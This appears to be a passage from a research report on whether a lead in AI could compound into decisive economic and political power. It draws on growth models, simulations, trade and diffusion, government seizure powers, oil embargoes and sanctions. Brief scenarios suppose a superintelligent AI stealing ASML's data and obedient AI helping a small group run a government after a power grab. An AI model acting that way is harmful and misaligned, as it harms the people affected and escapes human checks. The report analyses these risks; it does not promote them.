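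Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, introduced a related term for an economic lead that compounds until rivals can no longer restore the balance. The definition depends on whether the gap is widening, not on how big it is. A country that earns only 30% more than its rival has a decisive economic advantage if the gap keeps widening whatever the rival tries, but one that earns five times as much doesn't if the gap is closing. Sytsma stresses that having the advantage is different from wanting to dominate others with it, and that a rival might still overturn it.

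### How a lead of a few years could grow

When two economies both grow by 3% a year, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Davidson expects this to change once machines can do both cognitive and physical work. An economy could then reinvest its output in AI and robots, and its growth would speed up as it got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

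Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow by 3% a year. The smaller one needs about 14 years to reach the larger one's present size. If both follow the same accelerating path, the smaller one stays 14 years behind. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller one. A footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives this calculation.

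Davidson's charts use an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If the larger economy starts at 150 and grows by 3% in the first year, while the smaller starts at 100, the equation gives:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
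| 0 | 150 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 375 | 167 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 250 | 6 |
| 33 | 15,000 | 294 | 51 |

The equation predicts that the larger economy becomes infinite soon after year 33, so it must stop being accurate before then. It still shows how a modest lead could become huge within a few years, after decades in which the lead hardly seemed to matter.

The argument works only if growth accelerates. If both economies doubled every year, the ratio between them would never change. Binder's maximum growth rate is constant for a given technology, so technology has to keep improving for the ratio to grow. Davidson and Hadshar think it would keep improving. Based on how costs have fallen in related industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled, though Forethought found no trustworthy data on robots themselves.

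A weakness in the argument is that it treats a larger economy as a more technologically advanced one. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so at 3% growth Britain would need about 70 years to reach America's current size, but British technology is not 70 years behind. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, includes the similar idea that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead. That would be true only if the extra output came from better technology rather than more of the same machines. Britain keeps up by trading with the United States and copying American inventions, and the countries that a leader was trying to leave behind could do the same.

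### Trade and self-sufficiency

Two countries that trade freely benefit from each other's machines and inventions, so they grow partly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could stop trading with the rest and still outgrow them. A country with a quarter could hardly negotiate its way to half, because without a deal its share of the world economy would become tiny.

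Davidson cites Britain to argue that one country could reach half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If advanced AI made American output eight times as large relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise to about 73%. The same increase would give China two-thirds. Britain is a weak precedent, however, because its rise took four centuries and never brought it close to half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, but they would have to agree to act as one.

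Davidson argues that a leading country could cut off trade and accept a temporary loss of output, even though no country can make everything that growth requires. Suppose the United States had 60% of world output and cut all trade, and output everywhere fell to a third of its old level. The United States would still have 60% of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would regain its old size in about 19 months. Davidson thinks a leader would more likely cut ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms.

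The reply assumes that every country loses the same fraction of its output. If American output fell by two thirds while the other countries' output fell by only one third, because they could still trade with one another, the American share would drop from 60% to 43%, and the others could then outgrow the United States. A country that wants to break away therefore has to be larger than the others and also depend on them less than they depend on it. The United States would find the second condition hard to meet while it lacked rare earth refineries and lithography machines.

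Davidson discussed this problem with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. Davidson suggested that ASML might help the leading AI company only on very good terms, because it could wait a few months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo expected a superintelligent AI to find a way around this, perhaps by stealing ASML's data, buying the company or outbidding it for its suppliers' parts. Davidson replied that ASML keeps its secrets on machines with no internet connection and in people's heads. He added that ASML built up its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so even a much better AI would need months to reproduce them.

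Neither of them can know how long that would take. But if a leader were only six months ahead and spent most of that time rebuilding one company's machines, it would have little of its lead left.

### Copying the leader

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection from technological diffusion, the spread of techniques from their developers to those who copy, buy or steal them. Followers can often copy what leaders had to invent, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even publishing results can help competitors. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it showed that the model did better when it used more computing power to think, and Davidson argues that this made similar systems much easier to build.

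The leader's companies would also spread its technology. AI that can design better robots is worth more to someone who has a factory, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by telling German workers how to build new robots with the machines they already have. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. Even if one AI company kept the profit, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots and the German government could tax them.

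For the United States to outgrow everyone else, its government would have to exclude other democracies and ban many of these sales, which would make Americans poorer for a time. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might do this, using obedient AI to run the government and block the sales, or that the United States and its allies might act together against authoritarian countries by extending the existing controls on AI chips. So far those controls have not stopped diffusion.

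Kokotajlo thinks copying will matter much less once AI drives progress. If AI speeds up the leader's progress a hundredfold, engineers in another country who take apart a new product will still work at human speed, and the product will be obsolete before they can make their own. Leaks would also decline because few humans would know the important secrets.

Davidson objected that other countries would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as well as invention. Kokotajlo replied that AI six months behind might be far too weak to keep up if most of the progress happened in those six months. Davidson partly conceded this, estimating that in a very rapid takeoff a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But progress from better software would eventually slow, and other countries would then get AI about as good as the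 leader's, possibly with years of industrial growth still to come.

Kokotajlo had argued since *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead could be decisive even if AI progressed gradually. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* later called a key argument in that post "importantly flawed" but defended an improved version. According to the review, no country won such an advantage in the Industrial Revolution because spies had decades and a whole economy to steal from, but a single AI company might have to guard its ideas for only a few years or months. The review adds that hoarding could fail because a company that doesn't sell its innovations gives up income and may lose to competitors that sell theirs.

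The disagreement turns largely on how much industry the leader can build before its lead in AI ends. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of the world's industry, and that only its industry grows during its head start. Its share at the end would be:

| Time for its industry to double | After a 6-month head start | After a 2-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32% | 57% |
| 3 months | 57% | 99% |
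| 1 month | 96% | over 99.9% |

With a six-month head start, industry would have to double about every four months for the leader to pass half. In Binder's model of the transition, the American economy takes four to five years to double the first time, which is much too slow. Kokotajlo's view therefore requires superintelligent AI to invent much faster ways of building things almost at once, perhaps with nanotechnology. Davidson and Kokotajlo both give that more than a 5% chance, which is enough to take seriously, but on current evidence diffusion looks more likely to stop a country with a short lead.

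Diffusion may also work less well than in the twentieth century. In an episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*, the economist Phil Trammell discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. One possible reason is that poor countries often attracted factories by offering cheap labour, which would no longer help them if robots were cheaper.

### Whether a bloc would hold together

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent for some of its members to outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them join up and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join.

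Davidson gives several reasons why a bloc might form anyway. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises to one another. A shared ideology such as democracy might also hold them together. If the leader is a single country, its government can stop half the country from breaking away. The argument about a single government is convincing. Ideology seems less reliable, because smaller members would still have reason to trade secretly with outsiders in case the largest member turned on them.

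### The leader in AI and the leader in manufacturing

The country with the best AI may not be the one best placed to build robots and factories. The United States has the larger economy by market value, but much of its output is in fields like healthcare, finance and software, which don't build factories. China is well ahead in the industries that would have to expand first. The table gives approximate figures for 2024. The last column shows how long American industry would take to catch up if it doubled every year while China's stood still.

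| | China | United States | Head start the US would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added | $4.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | 8 months |
| Electricity generated | 10,100 TWh | 4,400 TWh | 14 months |
| Industrial robots in use | 2.0 million | 0.4 million | 28 months |
| Crude steel output | 1,005 million tonnes | 80 million tonnes | 44 months |

China is also adding robots faster. Its factories installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000.

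If the American lead in AI is three to fourteen months, it could make up for China's advantage in manufacturing and perhaps in electricity, but not in robots or steel. The steel figure probably overstates China's advantage, since much of its steel goes into buildings and the United States can import more. The comparison also leaves out American allies. Japan, Germany and South Korea make many of the robots and machine tools that China doesn't, and China still depends on foreign technology for the best chips. Together, the United States and its allies would be much closer to China in heavy industry and ahead of it in chip-making.

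Authoritarian governments might also build faster. Forethought's podcast raises the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI but win the race to industrial dominance. Such a state can overrule local objections to a power station or a mine, and it has less to fear from workers whose jobs disappear. American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment in 2024, and Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023, according to Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*

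Consumption may matter even more. In Binder's figures for plants that run as they do today, consumption lengthens the doubling time from 18 months to 36. At those rates, an economy that reinvested all its output would grow 16-fold in six years, while one that let people consume part of it would grow only fourfold. Chinese households consume only about 40% of GDP, compared with about two-thirds in the United States, and the Chinese government could probably hold consumption down longer than an elected government could.

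But democracies can also mobilise when they feel threatened. During the Second World War the United States devoted around 40% of its output to the military and built more aircraft than Germany and Japan combined. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* that an economy could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. If voters saw China pulling ahead, they might accept automation that they would otherwise oppose, but they might do so several years too late.

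### Could one company do it?

A company would start with far less than a country, but it could coordinate better. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop thousands of competing firms from selling technology abroad, whereas a company can refuse to sell its own. Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company would outgrow the world.

In this scenario, one company automates AI research before anyone else and becomes the only supplier of the best AI. It keeps its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. Because AI does most cognitive work, the company controls nearly all of the world's cognitive work, but it still owns few factories.

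Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, four times world GDP. The company can buy only a small part of that. But suppose it acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories that can build more of themselves, and has nine months before a competitor catches up in AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would grow to 2⁹ = 512 times its original size, or $512 trillion, more than everyone else's combined.

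The plan fails if industry grows only as fast as Davidson estimates it could soon after AI reaches human level. If capital doubles once a year, $1 trillion becomes less than $1.7 trillion in nine months and takes almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. Davidson therefore thought a company was unlikely to outgrow the world at that stage.

The starting trillion is more plausible than the doubling time, since four American technology companies are spending a combined total of about two-thirds of that on AI data centres in 2026. But data centres alone can't build more data centres, so a company would have to spend a similar sum on mines, metalworks, chip plants and robot factories, many of which belong to firms that would demand a share of the gains.

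Davidson later edited the article to say that the company's lead should be measured from a later point than the moment AI matched humans, which the original version had used. By the time software improvements ran out, the company would have much smarter AI and more experience with robots, so its factories might double faster. In the comments, Davidson suggested a more plausible version, with a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and a doubling time that starts at a month and then gets shorter. Six monthly doublings would produce only $16 trillion. To reach $400 trillion in six months, the company's capital would have to double about every 17 days on average. Davidson still thinks this is unlikely on these numbers, but is less confident than before.

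A company might not need to reach the full $400 trillion, since much of the world's capital is buildings and old machines that would be of little use to an automated economy. But it would still have to hide or defend a vast industrial build-up on some government's territory. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists several possible outcomes, including one in which the first project to build human-level AI gradually becomes a de facto world government and another in which competitors soon catch up and not much happens.

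### What simulations suggest

Sytsma models a leader and a follower, which could be countries or blocs. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and hardware, meaning the data centres, energy and other infrastructure that AI needs. Some versions also include a gap in other capital. Each gap can close on its own as the follower copies and invests, but a gap in one area can also widen the others.

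For example, a leader that uses AI more widely learns more from experience, which improves its AI and encourages still wider use. When hardware is plentiful, this loop makes the gap grow if

*βρ* > *λ*₁*λ*₂

Here *β* is how strongly wider use improves the leader's AI, *ρ* is how strongly better AI widens its use, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. In an example where *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.2, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the leader pulls away. If *β* is instead 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.25, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

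When hardware is scarce, the leader can still widen its lead by spending its extra income on more hardware. This part of the model is the most relevant to control of production capacity. A shortage of chips or power slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the leader can afford to add capacity faster than the follower.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, to see whether its income would reach 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If incomes started equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get there. The leader reached that gap in 39–62% of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded, while the follower caught up in only about a fifth.

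These shares depend heavily on the assumption that a lead in AI quality can reinforce itself. Sytsma drew the rate of self-reinforcement evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, where any value above zero means that a lead tends to grow. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore started with self-reinforcing AI progress. More than three-quarters of those reached a hundredfold gap, making up 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that did. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so runs reached one, or roughly one in 18. Of those, 80 got there by reinvesting income in hardware and two through learning from use. For someone who doubts that AI progress reinforces itself, these results imply a much lower chance of a hundredfold gap than the overall figures, which Sytsma doesn't present as forecasts.

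The gap also tended to grow faster when AI progress sped up further AI progress. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's shorter article on the study, gives a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap with this feedback and about 14.5 years without it.

Sytsma also tested how the follower might respond. Denial means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and new infrastructure. Containment means using standards and purchasing rules to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap if the follower acted once the leader's income was five times its own.

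| Response | AI progress feeds on itself | AI progress doesn't feed on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When AI progress fed on itself, strong denial worked about 25% of the time if the follower started early enough, up from 12%. Sytsma's conclusion that early, weaker action beats late, stronger action seems too general. When AI progress didn't feed on itself, strong denial was three times as effective as weak denial started at the same time, and delaying it somewhat made little difference.

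Denial would work only if the follower controlled something the leader needed. China could attempt it with magnets, or the United States with chips. The model represents all hardware as a single quantity, so it can't show what would happen if the leader had plenty of chips and power but no dysprosium. It could therefore understate how much a follower could do with one effective chokepoint.

A two-bloc model also leaves out everyone else. The Netherlands might sell lithography machines to both sides or refuse to sell to the leader. Several followers might pool their markets and research, which is the basis of the trade objection to Davidson's argument. Other countries might join the leader and widen the gap. The model also assumes that AI does what its owners want, which may not be true of systems able to do every human job.

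### Claiming resources in space

Even a country that outgrew the rest might not stay ahead. Once it approached the limits of what technology allows, it would have little left to invent, and others could catch up by copying. The leader could avoid this by using its temporary advantage to claim resources that nobody yet owns.

Most of those resources are in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that collected all of the sun's energy might, in principle, produce a billion times as much as one limited to sunlight on Earth, if it had enough raw materials to build the collectors. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, other countries would have only a tenth of that energy, even if they later copied every machine the leading country had.

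Davidson separates this from the harder question of whether a race for space could create dominance. A country with 60% of world output might end up with only 60% of the new resources, particularly if the others saw the danger and launched their own missions. But a small head start could matter a lot if machines in space built more machines from local materials. If their number doubled every year, a country that started five years before another would have 32 times as many machines and might already occupy the best sites.

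Rockets would be an early chokepoint in such a race. The American company SpaceX already launches most of the mass that reaches orbit. But once the first factories in space could supply themselves, they would need few further launches, so control of rockets would matter much less to their owners.

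## When economic leverage becomes political control

A country or company that outgrew the rest would be extremely rich, but other governments would still have courts, police and weapons. Even an irreplaceable supplier usually gets only some of what it asks for.

### What a supplier can win

| Outcome | Example | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| A better price | Korean memory makers charged several times more in 2026 than a year earlier | Buyers had few alternatives |
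| A policy concession | The United States suspended its blacklist rule after China announced new rare earth controls | One government could restrict all the sellers |
| Lasting dependence | Japan still relied on China for heavy rare earths long after the 2010 dispute | Replacements were slow and unprofitable |
| Power to decide for others | American occupation officials drafted Japan's constitution in 1946 | Japan had lost a war |

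A company can raise its price on its own, but to change a law it usually needs a government to act for the whole industry. If one firm refuses to sell until the law changes, its competitors will take the orders. To keep a country dependent, the supplier must also stop it from finding replacements after a first threat gives it a reason to look.

Controlling another country's political decisions is much harder. In the earlier bargaining example, an industry that would lose 400 without an input will give up at most 400 to keep it. If its government values control of its own courts at 1,000, the government will accept the loss and keep the courts. A supplier could dictate every decision only if a cut-off would hurt the country more than losing its independence would. Few economic threats are that large, since countries can survive being much poorer.

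Control of one government would not be enough either. Hadshar points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that succeeded in a power grab could still be far from controlling all of them.

### The state where the factory stands

Owning mines and factories can be a weakness for a company. Before an oil company drills, it can choose between countries, and they compete to offer it good terms. Once it has drilled, it can't move the wells, which weakens its bargaining position. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in 1971. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion refinery because it expects to earn $1 billion a year after running costs. Once the refinery exists, the host government can tax away almost the whole billion, and the company will still do slightly better by running the plant than by abandoning it.

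A government can also seize a factory on its territory. Mexico nationalised its foreign-owned oil industry in 1938, and most of the big Middle Eastern producers did the same in the 1970s. A company that had leverage over its customers because it owned the only factory for a vital component would therefore still be vulnerable to pressure from the state where the factory stood.

*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains that the US government can seize almost any private property, including company shares, if it pays just compensation. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its stock market launch, and Porcaro suggests that the government might get control for much less. Even if the government paid the full price, the owners would lose their say over the technology while keeping their wealth.

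A president can't simply order such a seizure, though. During the Korean War, President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made the government give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents narrower powers over industry. It originally also let them requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The president can still require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders, and can offer loans, subsidies and guaranteed purchases to expand production. Before compelling anyone, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government couldn't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market (Congressional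 Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Congress must periodically renew most of these powers, and it let them lapse for some weeks in late 2025.

In March 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the Act to order the oil company Sable Offshore to restart an oil field and pipeline in California, blaming state policies for leaving the region and the armed forces dependent on foreign oil (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit*, 2026). The Justice Department says the field has since sent about 30,000 barrels a day to California. In August a federal judge ruled that the Act can override state law, but Goldberg expects further legal challenges (*Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, 2026).

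The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that the pipeline's operator was desperate for revenue and asked Wright to issue the order. If so, a power meant for directing companies may have helped one get around a state government.

The Pentagon has also threatened to use the Act against an AI company. Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Act to force it to comply, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). No president had used the Act to make a company supply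 a product it considered unsafe, according to an expert quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

Anthropic refused, and the government chose the blacklist. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August the court ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. It also noted that the government had contradicted itself by treating the company as essential to national security and, days later, as a danger to it. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official insisted in September that the designation still stood. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic is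 fighting a separate designation in another court.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms but couldn't impose its own. Hegseth told the company that the military had many other vendors. A company years ahead of its competitors would have had much more leverage.

Governments can also restrict what a company sells without seizing its buildings. In 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the United States briefly put export controls on the model, according to Binder.

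### Why a government might hold back

A government that relies on a company's AI to run its army and tax office might not dare to seize the company. Suppose an automated factory produces goods worth 100 a year with its owner's AI, and the host government takes 40 of that in tax. If the factory would produce only 30 without that AI, the government would lose 10 a year by seizing it. But if another company's AI could raise output to 90, the government would gain 50. The owner is therefore safe only while its AI is far better than anything else the government can get, and a lead of a few months may not be enough.

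The Pentagon did depend on Anthropic to some extent. Its blacklist let the military keep using the company's services during a six-month transition, according to Lawfare, and the government was still discussing work with a newer Anthropic model in August. But the court found that Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the models it had already supplied or enforce its restrictions technically. A company in that position can't switch off the current model, though it can refuse to provide the next one. Its leverage would grow if the government needed every upgrade to keep up with a foreign rival.

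A company can also spread its assets over many countries, so that no single government can seize a working business. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent many of them to a plant in China to be cut up and packaged. China blocked exports from the plant, carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

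Spreading its assets, however, gave two governments power over Nexperia instead of one, and its customers suffered when the two governments disagreed. The Dutch government backed down largely because another state was willing to retaliate. Having plants in both countries would protect a company less if neither state wanted to defend it.

Officials may also tolerate a monopoly because the government shares in its profits. A government that owns part of a company earns more when that company can charge more. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in the rare earth producer MP Materials, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The incentive would be stronger if officials or their families held the shares themselves.

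The East India Company shows that a trading company can become a ruler, though it needed soldiers to do so. After its army had won several battles in India, the British company gained the right in 1765 to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest regions in the world. Many members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament gradually tightened its control over the company, but only took over its Indian territories in 1858, almost a century later, after a huge uprising.

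Seizure would not necessarily make power less concentrated, because it would stop a company's executives from dictating terms but might give a president direct control of the same factories and AI. Hadshar warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that it might be better if building human-level AI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Whether a government project would be safer depends on how well courts and legislatures could check the government.

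### The oil embargoes of 1973 and 1941

States can't nationalise a refinery on another state's soil. They can give in, wait or fight. Two oil embargoes ended very differently.

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers announced they would cut production every month until Israel withdrew from the land it had occupied in 1967. They also stopped all oil sales to the United States and the Netherlands because both countries supported Israel. At the worst point, in December, the non-communist world had about 9% less oil than before, according to the historian Daniel Yergin. The price rose from about $3 a barrel to almost $12 by January.

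The Arab producers that imposed the 1973 oil embargo got a higher price for their oil, which lasted for years, and some policy concessions. In November 1973 the European Community called on Israel to end the occupation, and Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, issued a similar statement. But these statements required little of Europe and Japan, and the United States kept supporting Israel. Oil companies rerouted their tankers so that the embargoed countries lost about as much oil as everyone else. The embargo did give the United States more reason to broker a ceasefire line quickly, and Israel pulled back from part of the Sinai. When most of the Arab producers lifted the embargo in March 1974, Israel still held most of the occupied land.

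The importing countries then set up the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to hold emergency stocks of oil, and the United States began building its own reserve. A rival that can share out a moderate shortage may therefore do best to wait and then reduce its dependence. It could instead try to seize the source, as American officials considered doing. British intelligence analysts concluded in December 1973 that the United States might occupy oilfields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi if the crisis dragged on, according to files that Britain released 30 years later.

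Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 after an American oil embargo. It had been fighting in China for four years and got about 80% of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Many historians think Roosevelt meant to license some oil shipments, but officials released none of the frozen money to pay for them, and the freeze became a complete embargo. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut off oil to Japan.

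Washington wanted Japan to leave Indochina and China. Japan's navy had enough oil for about two years, or 18 months if it had to fight, so each month of negotiation left it weaker. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and within a few months it had taken the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The embargo caused a severe shortage, but Japan didn't withdraw because its leaders thought giving up their conquests would be worse than a war many of them expected to lose if it lasted.

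The oil producers of 1973 threatened countries that could manage with less oil, while the United States threatened Japan, which would soon have been unable to fight. Japan's stockpile helped set the date of its attack, because it had to act while it still had fuel. Licensing can also become a full embargo without a leader clearly deciding on one, which is a real risk with China's current rare earth licences.

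Fast industrial growth could create the same pressure to act early. Suppose two equal rivals dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 40 to either. In two years, one will be four times as strong as the other and have a four in five chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth 64 to the stronger side, so it would never concede more than 36. Since 36 is less than 40, the side about to fall behind does better by fighting now, unless the other can make a promise that will still bind it once it is stronger.

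Nuclear weapons change this calculation. If war would destroy 90% of what is at stake, fighting now is worth only 5, and waiting looks much better. A nuclear-armed rival might still choose smaller attacks, such as sabotaging data centres or robot factories, if it thought these would slow the leader without starting a full war.

### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, later joined by Barbara Oegg, is the largest study of sanctions in the twentieth century. It scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sender wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the scores and counts the case as a success if the result is at least 9. The 1990 edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases, or about a third.

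The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes, about 4% of all the cases in the original study. He attributed the result to the use of force in 18 cases, and in eight the target had never made the concession. Six were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions because the sender wanted better commercial terms rather than political change. The other three were unclear.

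Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a success for sanctions. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can replace war, so he counted a case as a failure if sanctions weakened a government and an army then removed it. Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to a success without achieving it alone. Pape's stricter test is better for deciding whether a supplier could rule others by economic means, because it leaves out what armies achieved.

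The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which gives the more generous count, still found that sanctions succeeded in about a third of cases, and more often when the demand was small. They succeeded in about half of the cases in which the sender wanted a modest policy change, such as the release of a prisoner, but in only about 30% of attempts to change a regime or make it more democratic.

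These rates may understate the power of a threat. If a government gives in to a threat, nobody imposes sanctions, and the case never enters the data. Most sanctions have also restricted goods the target could buy elsewhere, and few have involved something like magnets, which come almost entirely from one country. A threatened rival should therefore expect to resist most demands, but shouldn't assume it could withstand a total cut-off of an input it can't replace.

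### Turning industrial output into weapons

If economic pressure alone rarely gives one state control of another, a leading state might turn its industry into military strength. Binder notes that American war planners funded early input-output tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms. An automated economy could outproduce its rivals in weapons from shells to drones, while needing no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country with automated industry might have more firepower than a much larger one without it.

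Binder's two-year head start would give the leader four times the production, but not four times as many weapons straight away. Suppose two countries start with 100 units of weapons each and have been making 10 a year. The leader's production now doubles every year, and the follower's starts doubling two years later. If neither loses any weapons, their arsenals would grow like this:

| | Leader's arsenal | Follower's arsenal | Ratio |
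|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 160 | 120 | 1.3 |
| After 4 years | 400 | 180 | 2.2 |
| After 6 years | 1,360 | 420 | 3.2 |

In the first two years, when the follower is furthest behind in industrial growth, its old weapons still protect it fairly well. The leader's advantage would be even smaller if it put most of its early output into new factories, which it would have to do to keep doubling. A rival might closely watch the leader's choice between weapons and faster growth for signs of its intentions.

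Factories also need time to switch to making weapons. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941 and didn't reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944. Automated factories might switch faster because robots can download new instructions, but they would still need new tools, explosives and test flights.

The longer a war lasts, the more production matters relative to existing stocks. The United States may have used more than half of its stock of four important munitions, including Tomahawk missiles, in its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to an analysis cited in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Hegseth told Congress that replacing them could take "months to years". President Trump then invoked a part of the Defense Production Act that lets arms makers work together on shortages through voluntary agreements.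 Even compulsion could not have produced missiles from factories that hadn't been built.

Nuclear weapons limit what even a huge conventional advantage can achieve. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet the United States can't dictate its laws. If a rival has 200 warheads that can reach the leading country, whose defences stop 95% of them, ten still get through. Being four times as productive wouldn't solve that problem. Stead and Hobbs include the loss of rivals' deterrent among their routes to extreme power, and a leading country might eventually cause that by building enough interceptors, or by finding and destroying their missiles first. This would probably take new technology as well as greater output, and a rival that saw it coming would have strong reasons to act beforehand.

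### When rulers no longer need their citizens

A few people could end up in charge of a dominant country only if they also escaped control at home, and automation might help them do that.

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, partly because millions who had served in the war did not have it. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but the attempt failed when soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament. Stead and Hobbs note that rulers have also depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them. AI that did all this work loyally would remove much of the restraint that this dependence places on rulers. Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings would also lose their force if people had no valuable labour to withhold and faced an automated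 army.

Oil-rich countries give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income and religion. Ross suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces, and that oil created few of the industrial and office jobs that help people organise.

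Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Many oil states were poor and autocratic before anyone found oil, so comparing them with other countries could be misleading. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic.

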